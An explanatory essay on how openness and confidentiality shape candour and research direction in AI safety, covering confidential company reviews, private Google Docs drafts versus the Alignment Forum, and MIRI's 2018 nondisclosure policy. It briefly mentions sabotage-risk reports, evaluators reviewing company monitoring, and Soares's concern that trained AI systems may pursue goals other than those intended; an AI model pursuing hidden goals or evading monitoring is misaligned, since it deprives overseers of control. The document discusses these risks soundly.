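# How openness and confidentiality affect candour and research direction in AI safety

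## Discussion settings and what changes between them

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence talk to each other in many settings, from open internet forums to reviews under contract inside AI companies. A setting consists of who hears a statement, who may repeat it, whether a name goes with it, and how long the record lasts. For example, a researcher could say "I do not think this company's safety argument holds" in a public post, a comment on a colleague's draft, a closed meeting, a company chat channel or a confidential report. The setting affects how much the researcher risks by saying it and how likely it is that someone who knows better will answer.

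People in AI safety still disagree about how much of this talk to keep private. In 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, made secrecy the default for its new research. In October 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust", as Chan reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

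AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm through malfunction, misuse or loss of human control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) divides the technical side into four areas: assessing risks, building systems that behave as intended, controlling them after release, and preparing society for failures. Its list excludes policy research, though many organisations that do technical safety research do that too. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety teams. Nonprofits do a large share of the work, as do university groups, government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent researchers. One nonprofit, METR, tests what AI models can do and reviews companies' safety claims.

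The field is small but growing fast, with roughly a thousand people at dedicated organisations in 2025. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Silva objects to what the field counts as harm, since only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Silva also describes the field as an insular community that grew up mainly outside universities. A count of conference papers therefore misses much of the field's debate, which takes place in forum posts, shared documents and offices.

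### One sentence in five settings

A safety argument is a company's case that a model is safe enough to use or release. The table lists the usual conditions faced by someone who doubts such an argument.

| Setting | Who hears it | Who may repeat it | Is there a name on it? | How long the record lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public post | Anyone | Anyone | Usually, or a pseudonym | Indefinitely, since copies outlive deletion |
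| Invited draft | Readers the author chose | By custom, nobody without asking | Yes, among the readers | As long as the author keeps the file |
| Meeting under the Chatham House Rule | Those present | Those present, without naming the speaker | Only in the room | As long as anyone's notes do |
| Company chat channel | Colleagues in the channel | Colleagues; outsiders only with permission | Yes | As long as the company keeps its logs |
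| Confidential review | The company and the reviewers | Whoever the contract allows | Usually the reviewing organisation's | As long as the contract and any published report provide |

A criticism in a public post reaches the company, its rivals, journalists and whoever decides on the author's next job or grant. It also reaches strangers, one of whom may know a fact that settles the question. Knowing who will read it, the author may well soften "I do not think it holds" to "I have some questions about the monitoring section".

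When an author shares a draft and asks for objections, commenters risk little socially by being blunt, and the author can fix the argument before anyone else sees it. If the draft later becomes public, the comments are normally left out, so outside readers do not learn that anyone objected, whether or not the author fixed the argument.

The Chatham House Rule is named after a London institute for international affairs, which formally adopted it in 1927, according to RFF's *Chatham House Rule*, a guide that the American research institute wrote for its own events. Chatham House says participants "are free to use the information received", but they may not reveal who said it, whom the speaker works for, or who else took part. A participant may therefore report that somebody at the meeting doubted a company's safety argument, but readers cannot tell whether the doubt came from a leading specialist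 or a competitor's lobbyist. In a field as small as AI safety, a favourite example or turn of phrase can still identify the speaker. Political Dictionary's *Chatham House Rule* explains that the Rule relies on trust, and that people who break it may be excluded from later meetings. Chatham House itself holds most of its events on the record, uses the Rule only occasionally, and has a stricter "off the record" format for when the Rule gives too little protection.

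In a company chat channel, the speaker is an employee, and the readers are the people who could fix the argument, including some of the speaker's managers. The audience can also grow later, because a new executive, a lawyer gathering evidence or an outside evaluator may read the log a year after the message was sent. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) examine how independent evaluators could work inside AI companies with access much like an employee's, including access to internal messages. They warn that staff might then move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators cannot see, or self-censor, which means withholding or softening a belief because of the expected reaction, without being ordered to. They raise self-censorship as a risk to plan for and do not measure how often it happens.

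In a confidential review, an outsider sees the non-public evidence and then states a conclusion about it. METR (2026), for instance, read the unredacted version of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 and then published a review of it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) drew on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The public must take part of such a judgement on trust. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR tried to mark where evidence that readers cannot see had informed its conclusions.

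Who learns of the reviewer's doubt depends on terms that both sides agree beforehand. Charnock and colleagues say these usually include a promise of confidentiality, limits on taking copies off the premises, and rules for storing, deleting or inspecting the reviewers' notes. They also describe four levels of publication: nothing, only the fact that a review took place, a summary, or a detailed report. At the two lowest levels, the company hears the doubt, but nobody outside can find out whether it did anything about it.

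### Candour, honesty and disclosure

Candour means saying what one believes, including doubts, criticism and half-formed ideas, when doing so may harm the speaker. Honesty requires only that people not assert what they disbelieve. A researcher who thinks a safety argument fails but says nothing in the meeting is honest without being candid. Disclosure is the release of information by a person or an organisation.

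Disclosure, candour and correction don't always occur together. A company can disclose a two-hundred-page safety report in which none of its staff wrote down what worried them most. An engineer can be wholly candid in a chat channel without disclosing anything to outsiders. A law that makes companies publish more internal documents would increase disclosure, but it could reduce candour if employees began to write every memo with a journalist in mind. Frank remarks can help people correct errors, but someone still needs to check them because candid people can be wrong.

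### Four reasons for confidentiality

Companies and researchers keep information private for largely unrelated reasons, and a remedy that addresses one can be useless for another.

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The hazard may lie in specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, or in a general idea that a capable reader can work out alone. Drawing attention to public information can also help an attacker who did not know where to look. Bostrom observed that the better defenders focus on their greatest vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary. This is a problem for safety research because much of it consists of looking for vulnerabilities.

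Suppose someone doubts the company's safety argument because they know a working method for getting past its safeguards. Disclosing the method is much more hazardous than saying that the argument fails. A fitting response is to share the method only with people who can repair the safeguards, let the doubt circulate, and release the details after the repair. Heavier secrecy has risks too. Bostrom warned that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices that someone is hiding an idea may conclude that it is worth having.

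Disclosing commercially valuable information may harm only the firm that loses it. Bostrom called this a competitiveness hazard and counted non-disclosure agreements among the tools that firms use against it. A non-disclosure agreement is a contract not to reveal specified confidential information, such as training methods or unreleased products. Firms can often avoid the harm by separating the trade secret from the safety finding. Bengio and colleagues describe much research on managing AI risk as an "area of mutual interest" that rivals can share with little loss of competitive advantage, outside sensitive intellectual property, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Where the secret and the finding cannot be separated, an outsider can inspect both under contract. Charnock and colleagues would then give the company a narrow right to redact sensitive details from the published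 report, leave editorial control with the evaluator, and have the evaluator state whether the redactions matter to the conclusions.

Of the reasons organisations have for withholding information, reputation is the one they are least likely to admit. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) records that companies disclose less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Disclosing risks can lead to lawsuits, while capability results help sell the product. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that developers may hold back stress test results that suggest weak safeguards. Outsiders would most want to see these results. The remedies therefore take the choice of what to publish away from the company, through a legal duty to report or an evaluator with the right to publish unwelcome findings.

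A contract can also protect an organisation's reputation through a non-disparagement clause, which bars the signer from criticising the organisation, even with information that is already public. This restricts much more speech than a non-disclosure agreement. If a former employee, using only the company's published safety report, writes "I do not think this argument holds", the post reveals no secret and so does not breach the non-disclosure agreement. It could still breach a non-disparagement clause.

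Individuals also protect their reputations, which can affect what they study. Bostrom pointed out that serious academics may avoid a topic that attracts cranks, for fear of looking like one. Important problems then go unstudied, or the most capable people approach them with needless formalism and expensive equipment because cranks find those hard to imitate. Publishing more company documents does not reduce this fear. These researchers need colleagues who won't hold an unusual idea against them, or a way to share it anonymously.

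A related reason for privacy is the wish to think aloud. People often work out what they believe by saying it badly a few times, and few want the early versions on record. RFF's guide describes a similar purpose for the Chatham House Rule, which lets a group learn more candid information than it otherwise would. Thinking aloud needs only modest privacy, not a lifelong confidentiality agreement. The privacy can be temporary and cover only the speaker's name, and the group can still publish its conclusions.

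One policy often serves all four reasons at once, and outsiders cannot tell which of them motivated it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* notes that releasing information about a company's internal security and monitoring could create security problems and could also damage the company's reputation, so either concern could explain why a company redacts a paragraph about its monitoring.

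### Two hypotheses about privacy

Disputes over these settings involve two opposing views of privacy. Some people expect it to help researchers voice doubts they would keep from employers, rivals and crowds, and pursue ideas too strange or unfinished to defend in public. Others expect a closed group to miss mistakes, because it picks readers who tend to share its assumptions, and often nobody thinks to invite the person with the decisive objection. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* supports a version of the second view, arguing that companies can improve their safeguards by describing them, because outside experts use the descriptions to find weaknesses.

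Openness and privacy can help with different steps in error correction, the process by which someone notices a mistaken claim, challenges it, and gets it dropped or repaired. If *n* people read an argument, and each has a chance *p* of seeing the flaw and a chance *q* of speaking up after seeing it, the chance of at least one objection is 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ. Privacy raises *q* but lowers *n*. Suppose, as an invented example, that a thousand public readers each have a 2% chance of seeing the flaw and a 5% chance of speaking up if they do. At least one will object about 63% of the time. For ten private readers with the same chance of seeing the flaw but a 90% chance of speaking up, the figure is about 17%. If those ten are specialists who each have a 20% chance of seeing the flaw, it rises to about 86%.

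So a good deal depends on who takes part in the discussion. The formula also overstates how well small groups find flaws, because it assumes that readers find them independently, and ten colleagues with the same training and employer do not. If they share a blind spot, greater candour will not reveal it. Even a valid objection achieves nothing when the people who hear it are unable or unwilling to change the plan.

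The effect of privacy on research direction, meaning which problems and approaches people choose to work on, is harder to assess. Privacy might give people time to develop an unusual idea until it can withstand criticism, but it might equally let a group spend years on an approach that an outsider could quickly have shown to be hopeless. Telling these apart requires knowing what the group would have done in the open, and nobody runs the same research programme both privately and openly to compare the results.

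The available evidence is also skewed towards public settings. Anyone can find and count public corrections, but outsiders usually can't count the mistakes that colleagues catch, or all miss, in private documents.

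## Comments on private drafts and posts on public forums

Researchers often circulate a draft before they publish it, usually as a Google Doc in which invited readers can comment on particular lines. Wei Dai (2019), a computer scientist who has long written about AI risk, reported in *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs?* that invited drafts on AI safety often drew about ten times as many comments as a typical post on the AI Alignment Forum, a public website for research on keeping powerful AI systems in line with human values. Some of the commenters almost never wrote in public. Dai thought much of this effort was wasted. Authors left many of the comments out of the final version, to save space or because they disagreed, so the public never saw those arguments.

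Dai's tenfold estimate was an impression. The AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of August 2021 gives roughly 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments since 2018, or four to five comments per post. Ten times that would be about 45 comments per draft, though Dai noted that some comments on drafts only pointed out typos.

### Why people preferred private drafts

Several of the people who answered Dai's question on the discussion site LessWrong disliked having their passing thoughts on record. The user ESRogs guessed that this mattered especially to people who represent an organisation. Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong developer, agreed that anyone with an employer's reputation to protect, or with semi-secret information, has to think through the consequences before posting. Such people find public discussion unpleasant and do less of it.

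For many documents, though, Arnold thought secrecy mattered less than the freedom to be wrong. A loose remark in public can attract critics who miss its point or want to embarrass the speaker, who must then argue about a side issue or appear to have no answer. Lukas Gloor, who also answered, estimated that a comment polished for a public forum took three to five times as long to write, which often removed the motivation to comment at all, even though Gloor had no secret opinion to hide. If Gloor wrote that AIs might carry out some complicated sequence of actions, people who knew Gloor well would not take it for a confident forecast. In public, the same sentence seemed to need tedious qualifications.

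Oliver Habryka, also of the LessWrong team, thought a conversation can only be about as collaborative as its least trusting pair of participants allows. The number of pairs grows from 45 among ten readers to almost 500,000 among a thousand, so a large audience will nearly always include people who distrust each other.

The user Thrasymachus preferred the private system because an author usually knows who can improve a piece, and inviting everyone would lower the average quality of the feedback. An author who asks for criticism also implicitly promises to take it seriously, but doesn't owe that to every stranger who comments on a post. Another user added that invited readers feel the author has asked for them in particular. Thrasymachus also wanted any embarrassing mistakes to be seen by only a few people and not preserved in an internet archive.

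Other answers were about the software. In a Google Doc, readers can comment beside the sentence they object to, and the author can revise as the comments arrive. After publishing a blog post, the author has to collect the comments, write a second version and hope people return for it. Google Docs also has no votes, whereas LessWrong readers vote comments up or down, and the votes add up to a score called karma. One user had lost karma for misunderstanding an unclear article, and expected this to be a much worse problem with drafts posted there.

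Only some of these advantages depend on privacy, since a public page could also have line-by-line comments and no votes. In another LessWrong thread from 2019, *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF*, Rohin Shah, then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley, described a debate with the researcher TurnTrout that began in public comments and moved to private messages. Shah estimated that the private messages got them to a shared understanding about five times faster, and mainly credited the immediate replies. Shah said that privacy and the short message format helped somewhat, because neither of them had to justify statements that the other already accepted, and that the absence of other people talking did not help at all. This is one person's estimate from one conversation, but it suggests that live public chat might provide a good part of the benefit that people credit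 to privacy.

Shah also thought a newcomer would have learned almost nothing from the messages, and doubted being able to follow them two months later. Shah therefore posted a summary, which most people who debate in private don't do.

### Fear of losing the next invitation

Dai found commenting on private drafts more stressful than commenting on public forums. Thrasymachus had suggested that outsiders could earn access, since an author who sees somebody make good remarks will want to show that person the next draft. This frightened Dai, because a poor comment, or a failure to contribute anything good, might end the invitations. Dai would then miss many good arguments, and perhaps whole articles, because authors publish many drafts much later or never. The fear came from experience, as Dai had seen a couple of important drafts, still unpublished at the time, only after hearing of them by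 accident and asking. Dai also felt pressure to make a good first impression on commenters who were strangers because they never appeared on public forums.

Arnold called this a significant update. Arnold had assumed that a private space made most people feel safer, and now suspected that it did so mainly for the author. Shah had felt the same anxiety, though not strongly or often. On reflection, Arnold expected to feel it too when commenting on a draft among strangers or people of higher standing, and described commenting among familiar colleagues as dramatically different.

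The same draft can make an established colleague blunter and a newcomer more careful. This makes errors harder to catch, because a newcomer is less likely to share the group's blind spots. The author may not notice, since nobody else sees the objections that a nervous reader deletes, and a draft with forty comments from old friends looks well reviewed.

Thrasymachus agreed that the system's worst flaw was that capable people might never get into a circle of reviewers, but trusted the members of these circles to look out for good comments by outsiders. Thrasymachus added that readers could keep their private objections from being wasted by rewriting them as public ones. Another user replied that people generally do neither, and that occasional reminders would not change their incentives.

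### Who can write on the Alignment Forum

The public forums are partly closed too. LessWrong, a community forum about reasoning and decision-making, has hosted much of the debate about AI risk. Its developers launched the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 to replace an older site for technical research, according to the entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the EA Forum. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members look for the most effective ways to do good.

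Anyone can read the AI Alignment Forum and LessWrong. At its launch, the Alignment Forum had 50 to 100 members from organisations such as MIRI, OpenAI and DeepMind and their collaborators, and its organisers planned to add others slowly. Members can post and comment directly, and the software copies whatever they write to LessWrong, where non-members can reply. A member who thinks a LessWrong post or comment is good enough can promote it to the Alignment Forum, where its author can then answer replies.

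Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit work directly to the AI Alignment Forum. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to give at least one sentence of explanation if they reject a submission. Submissions appear on LessWrong while they await a decision. Full membership is harder to get than a job in the field, because several existing members must be excited about a candidate's work.

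Each site has its own karma. Non-members start earning Alignment Forum karma, and can vote with it, as soon as someone promotes a piece of their writing. Votes from people with more karma count for more. Habryka defended this as a way to give trusted people more influence without entirely blocking newcomers.

The administrators restricted membership because almost all the researchers they consulted before the launch said they would not take part in an open forum, since most open forums have poor discussions. A LessWrong administrator later argued that most academic fields hold such conversations in closed venues that outsiders can't even read. If that is right, vetting the writers brought more expert discussion into public view than an open forum would have.

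Non-members depend on members to promote their writing to the Alignment Forum. In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, a moderator admitted that for a time nobody had been actively promoting posts and comments or adding members. The moderator also found it hard to say which comments deserved promotion. One academic, who had helped to write a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, applied for membership three times and reached the administrators only through a personal contact. A software fault then stopped the academic from answering comments on the review. The administrators apologised, said they used applications to inform later rounds of invitations, and promised to fix the fault. Anyone can post a valid objection on LessWrong immediately, but a specialist who reads only the Alignment Forum may never see it.

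### Complaints about a dominant viewpoint and about votes

*Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* describes a retreat its author attended with many alignment researchers, the vast majority of whom wrote little or nothing on LessWrong or the Alignment Forum. The author had no chance to ask them why, but guessed that the reasons included harsh criticism, downvotes, a lack of response, and the feeling of losing a debate when the other person gets more votes. People differ in how much these things bother them, so deterrents strong enough to stop a thick-skinned person from posting rubbish will also stop some sensitive people from posting good work.

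Shah's main reason was that hardly anyone on the forum shared Shah's approach to the subject. Shah called the prevailing approach "viewpoint X" and associated it with five habits:

- concentrating on extremely superintelligent systems
- describing goals as utility functions, which are formulas that score outcomes
- preferring exact answers to methods that tolerate errors
- expecting each idea to connect, by logical steps, to a complete solution
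- thinking like a security engineer who assumes that an attacker will find any flaw

Shah objected mostly to the emphasis on utility functions and exactness, and thought the other emphases reasonable in moderation. Shah classed all of the roughly 20 latest posts, excluding newsletters and a retrospective, as viewpoint X, and could barely remember a comment from any other viewpoint. Shah had also written a long series for the forum, *Value Learning*, whose first two chapters were meant to lead readers with viewpoint X towards Shah's own view in the third. The third chapter got fewer votes than most of what came before it.

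This is suggestive, but Shah did the sorting alone, using a deliberately imprecise category, and the last part of a long series may lose readers whatever it argues. A survey of 34 invited users at the launch of the AI Alignment Forum also complicates the complaint. Asked how often they wanted to see various kinds of work, on a scale from 1 to 5, they gave theoretical research typical of MIRI or CHAI an average of 4.4 and machine-learning research typical of OpenAI or DeepMind an average of 4.2. These categories do not match viewpoint X exactly, since CHAI was Shah's own centre, but the early users said they wanted almost as much machine-learning work as theory. If little of it appeared, the more likely reason is that its authors expected few like-minded readers and stayed away, which left even fewer for anyone who might have posted later.

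Another researcher in the *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* thread stayed away because karma votes interfered with their motivation and research taste (their sense of which problems are worth pursuing). They did not want their taste to drift towards "LW average taste", and thought the field gained more from people who chose their own direction than from people who followed what was popular on LessWrong. They also disliked the forum's special badges and application process, which seemed to designate some people as officially approved experts. In their view, the membership list represented a particular viewpoint much better than it did the field.

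This comment is direct testimony that votes can influence research direction, from someone who noticed the influence and left. People who stayed and adjusted their interests without noticing would not have written such a comment. Nobody in the thread compared what researchers worked on before and after they joined, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The LessWrong team asked which features of private conversation mattered most, and said it had already discussed each of the problems in the original list. One idea was a broader alignment section on LessWrong, for people who came looking for AI research and found a page of unrelated posts. The thread's author proposed recruiting researchers with other views, but Shah doubted that this would lead to productive discussion, having already found it hard to talk with people whose views differed. Shah still planned to keep posting.

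In a later discussion, a LessWrong administrator partly defended the shared viewpoint, saying that the founders had never meant the Alignment Forum to be the central place for all alignment research and that shared background assumptions let people trust each other and make further progress. The administrator wished there were another forum for the rest of the field, and mentioned the possibility of renaming or closing the Alignment Forum. If the whole approach is mistaken, however, people who share those assumptions are likely to miss it.

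No change to votes or badges would remove all of the discomfort. In a dispute over how LessWrong users should criticise each other (in *All of Wei Dai's Comments + Replies*), Dai argued that it is essentially impossible to criticise someone strongly without giving offence, because such criticism almost necessarily implies that they deserve lower status for having written something seriously flawed. When the criticism is of a private draft, only a few people see this loss of status, and the author can still fix the flaw.

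### Governance drafts and technical doubts

Dai also found what looked like a serious mistake that readers of private drafts had missed. People who worked on AI governance, the policies and institutions that steer AI development, were discussing a good deal of strategy in private. Their drafts often took a long time to become papers or books, and they held some back as information hazards. They also worried about the unilateralist's curse, in which any one of several people can release something alone, so the person who most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. Dai obtained a small sample of these documents and thought it at least somewhat representative.

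All of them seemed to assume that, with a reasonable investment in safety, developers could build artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities) that was both safe and competitive with less careful rivals' systems. If so, the main task for governance is to prevent a race to the bottom, in which developers skimp on safety to get ahead. But technical researchers were discussing the possibility that no feasible investment would be enough. In that case, an agreement to spend more on safety would fail even if everybody kept it, and countries would eventually have to agree to stop, limit or slow the development or use of advanced AI.

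The technical researchers also kept some of their doubts private. Dai knew somebody who had left a safety organisation partly because they had come to think safe, competitive AI was too difficult, or at least that the organisation's approach would not work. Another researcher had told Dai privately that they had little idea how their work would contribute to such an AI, and as far as Dai knew had never said so in public. Governance researchers therefore could not read some of the strongest reasons for doubt, and few technical researchers had access to the governance drafts to raise objections.

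Dai raised the problem publicly without identifying the documents or their authors. One reader said the description matched their impression of governance researchers who were not closely involved in technical work, but had no simple remedy to offer. Another suggested persuading researchers at leading organisations, who could then pass the message on. Dai expected governance researchers to dismiss a few such messengers as outliers. Although Dai had complained about private comments going to waste, Dai wanted a private forum where both groups could discuss these doubts more frankly.

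Another participant had a very different impression of what researchers privately believed, but dropped the subject because the two could not settle the disagreement without discussing specific people. Privacy may have hidden the original mistake, if there was one, and it also kept them from finding out.

A more charitable reading is that the drafts assumed the easier case on purpose. One reader, whose views lay about midway between Dai's and those of a typical governance researcher, put the chance of transformative general AI within 20 years at about 10%, and the chance of the extreme international cooperation Dai had in mind at about 5%. Someone who accepts figures like these can take the technical doubts seriously and still spend most of their time on modest agreements, which are more likely to happen and help build credibility. Dai's sample is too small to settle this, and outsiders can't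 check whether a technical reviewer had already objected in the margin of a draft.

Even a frank private group depends on what other people publish. In a separate LessWrong debate, one participant argued that friends who meet in private to decide which policies to support mostly rely on evidence and arguments from public discussion. If everyone simplifies their public arguments to avoid attack, the private group reasons from those simplified versions. A governance researcher who had read only the published technical work could have got an overly hopeful picture this way.

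### Which proposals the forums built

When Dai asked about Google Docs in 2019, LessWrong already let authors share drafts, but it lacked many of the features that made Google Docs useful. In 2022, the site released a test version of a shared editor with line-by-line comments, suggested changes and control over who could read or edit a draft. *Suggestion*, a LessWrong post by a user who had tried draft comments, praises the feedback as fast and extremely valuable, and asks for the same kind of comments on published posts. In early 2026, *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* announced a replacement editor that has live saving and also allows authors to let AI models such as Claude comment on a draft.

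The developers have made less progress on releasing private comments later. Arnold had identified this as the main feature missing from Google Docs, where an author can't publish a finished article and the discussion behind it with one click. The developers acknowledged in 2022 that their own editor couldn't do this either, and the 2026 announcement lists no such feature. The difficulty is partly social, because commenters who know that the author may publish their remarks have to write for the public again, which brings back the polishing that Gloor wanted to avoid. If the author asks afterwards, every commenter needs a chance to refuse or edit, and those with the most damaging objections may be the most likely to refuse.

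A summary of the objections would avoid some of this. *An Alignment Journal*, an announcement by a team whose managing editors are Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay, describes a planned journal that would pay reviewers and credit them for their work. The journal would publish each accepted paper with a guide in which reviewers explain its intended audience, contributions and caveats. Readers would get the main criticisms without reading a transcript of the review. Only accepted papers would get a guide, so outsiders would not learn why reviewers rejected a paper. The journal would begin with theoretical and conceptual work that needs closer checking than a blog post gets but does not suit machine-learning conferences. This could make such work more rewarding to pursue.

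Another LessWrong user, Evan R. Murphy, responded to Dai's anxiety by proposing two settings for Google Docs. One would show a comment only to the document's authors, and the other would hide the commenter's name from other commenters. The LessWrong announcements of 2022 and 2026 include neither. Both settings would make a clumsy remark less risky, but they would also hide good remarks from the people who might send the next invitation. Newcomers need those people to notice them, so many might choose to sign their comments anyway. If only the author can see an objection, other readers can't build on it or point out that it is wrong.

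Someone in the *Disincentives for participating on LW/AF* thread suggested that researchers hire a secretary to write up their conversations. The researchers could then blame the secretary's notes if a remark later looked foolish. Others replied that anyone able to summarise technical talk well would soon have more important work to do. Participants in some private debates have since published edited versions themselves.

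One of the simpler ideas from 2019 was a "draft party", where people would share unfinished work in a public thread. The EA Forum now does something similar. *What do you want to see from the Forum team this year?* (Tremlett and Cheng, 2026) mentions two Draft Amnesty Weeks in 2025, which invite people to post pieces they would otherwise consider too rough. An amnesty lowers the standard readers expect, which helps with the fear of seeming careless, but it does little for a researcher whose employer would object to the content.

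Few people are available to develop the forums further. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, said in *Our 2026 Fundraiser* that it needed about $2 million to get through the next year, including its other projects. The page lists $1,457,155 raised. *Moving on from the EA Forum* estimates that the EA Forum has the equivalent of slightly more than one and a half full-time staff in 2026. In August 2026, the AI Alignment Forum was still introducing itself to newcomers with its 2021 FAQ.

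LessWrong's moderators also have to deal with many posts from new users each day that were written largely by AI. Under the 2026 policy, authors must put text that an AI wrote or substantially edited into a labelled block, and software rejects posts that look too much like unlabelled AI writing. The moderators want readers to be able to ask an author why they believe a sentence and get an answer from the person who thought it.

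Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, dictates posts and has an AI model tidy them up before a final edit. Nanda objected that the rules seemed to require labels on several of Nanda's most widely read articles. Nanda would have broken such a rule or moved the articles to a personal blog. The moderators answered that these articles were fine, and that light editing of dictated text needed no label.

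## MIRI's nondisclosed research, 2018 to 2020

The secrecy policy that MIRI announced in November 2018 went much further than sharing private drafts, which authors usually mean to publish eventually. According to Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, MIRI was the first AI research organisation to stop routinely publishing its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step would at least generate data about the consequences of such secrecy.

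### What MIRI was trying to build

In *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*, Nate Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, described the organisation's aim as "deconfusion", meaning the ability to think about a topic without accidentally talking nonsense. A ten-year-old who learns that 8 plus infinity is still infinity may try to subtract infinity from both sides and conclude that 8 equals zero. Mathematicians in 1700 were almost as confused about infinity, but later ones developed concepts that let an ordinary student avoid the mistake. Soares thought that AI researchers, himself included, were still similarly confused about what it means to aim a powerful AI system at a goal.

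Developers train most modern AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers to reduce its errors, so nobody designs the reasoning that results. Soares feared that a very capable system trained this way would pursue something other than what its developers had trained it for. He compared the training to evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans use birth control.

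From 2017, MIRI looked for an alternative to gradient descent that people could understand and direct from the start. The ideas came from Soares, Benya Fallenstein and MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. The researchers also looked for parts of thinking that they could make transparent, and built software to test their intuitions about alignment problems. They wrote much of it in Haskell, a programming language popular with mathematicians. Soares admitted that most outsiders would find the work academic, and that it would not soon produce software that could sort pictures of cats. MIRI did not release the technical details.

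Under the new policy, which MIRI called "nondisclosed by default", most results stayed internal unless MIRI explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Most research groups publish by default. MIRI still published some theory, and it kept the option of sharing a finding only with certain outside groups. It had been cautious about publishing even before the policy. One supporter recalled that MIRI took almost six months to decide whether to release logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

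### Soares's argument for secrecy

Soares thought an insight about alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. He compared such insights to two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps a lower and an upper bound for each number, so that users know how large the rounding error could be. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster. If alignment insights are like that, he reasoned, MIRI should spread them as widely as it can. Probability theory can't classify a photograph by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. An alignment insight might similarly lead to more capable AI five or ten years later, and Soares thought it very hard to tell beforehand which insights would. He concluded that MIRI should wait before releasing its insights, possibly for a very long time.

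Soares conceded that this danger is smaller if deep learning is already close to producing general AI, because a new theory would then have little time to influence how anyone builds it. He did not want to rely on this, because MIRI's staff disagreed about how much time was left. The most capable systems have continued to come from deep learning, so it now seems less likely than it did in 2018 that MIRI's alternative foundations would speed up AI development.

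Soares reported that many at MIRI flinched away from ideas whose risks they had not yet assessed, and that they usually hadn't assessed them because it took a lot of effort. Someone who tries to think only of ideas that are fit to share will discard any that are only probably safe. Soares suspected that these discarded ideas might include most of the deep insights MIRI was looking for.

Secrecy let MIRI's researchers share ideas with colleagues before anyone assessed the risks. Someone had to assess an idea's risks only if MIRI wanted to publish it. A team that had a hundred ideas and wanted to publish three would have to check only those three.

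Soares's evidence that this worked came from closed retreats and rooms, where everyone understood that nothing would be shared outside without a long and irritating process that they all supported. Researchers reported thinking more freely there and brainstorming more widely. In a LessWrong comment on Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, David Manheim recognised the problem from biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. He agreed that keeping what one thinks about separate from what one discusses has a real downside.

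However, the researchers were reporting on themselves, and MIRI gave no numbers and had no comparison group, such as a similar retreat whose participants expected to publish. A retreat also takes people away from their email and puts them among colleagues for days. MIRI (2020) later noted that small research retreats seemed to produce unusually productive conversations, and presumed that much of this came from their novelty and limited length. During the pandemic, many of its researchers lived and worked together in the countryside, and they felt that research moved faster there. Most of their work had already been nondisclosed before the move, so secrecy does not explain the improvement. The closed retreats may also have helped by bringing colleagues together in a new setting.

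Soares also argued that outsiders would lose little from nondisclosure. He compared MIRI's work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams. James Clerk Maxwell later reduced them to a few equations, and most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Machine-learning researchers were not using logical induction, and Soares kept meeting people who had read MIRI's papers and deeply misunderstood why MIRI had written them.

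This seems to conflict with the fear that the same work could speed up AI, but both claims can be true if publication would probably achieve nothing but has a small chance of doing serious harm. Soares took a similar position years later, when he said that some of his ideas might speed up AI but that he was far from confident they would, since most ideas don't work. However, the less useful the notes are to a friendly reader, the less likely they are to help an unfriendly one.

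Lastly, explaining research takes time, and so does worrying about how it looks. Soares pointed to startup founders who valued secrecy because it helped them focus, though he didn't consider this a major reason on its own. The LessWrong user Ben Pace found this reason persuasive, and quoted the mathematician Alexander Grothendieck on the confidence he gained from working alone between 1945 and 1948.

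The time it takes to write up research is a better reason to publish rough notes than to keep the research secret. Another commenter, Donald Hobson, suggested that MIRI publish such notes once it understood an area well enough to be confident that they were safe, since dedicated readers would work through any scraps it put online. Somebody would still have to decide what was safe, and MIRI wanted to postpone that work.

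### The price MIRI expected to pay

Soares listed five costs and expected them to be substantial:

- MIRI would find it harder to attract new researchers and to judge them, because it would have fewer chances to try working with people.
- Researchers elsewhere would make slower progress without MIRI's insights.
- MIRI would get less scientific feedback from visitors and other outsiders.
- Donors would find it harder to know whether the work deserved support.
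- Keeping secrets would itself take effort and strain relationships.

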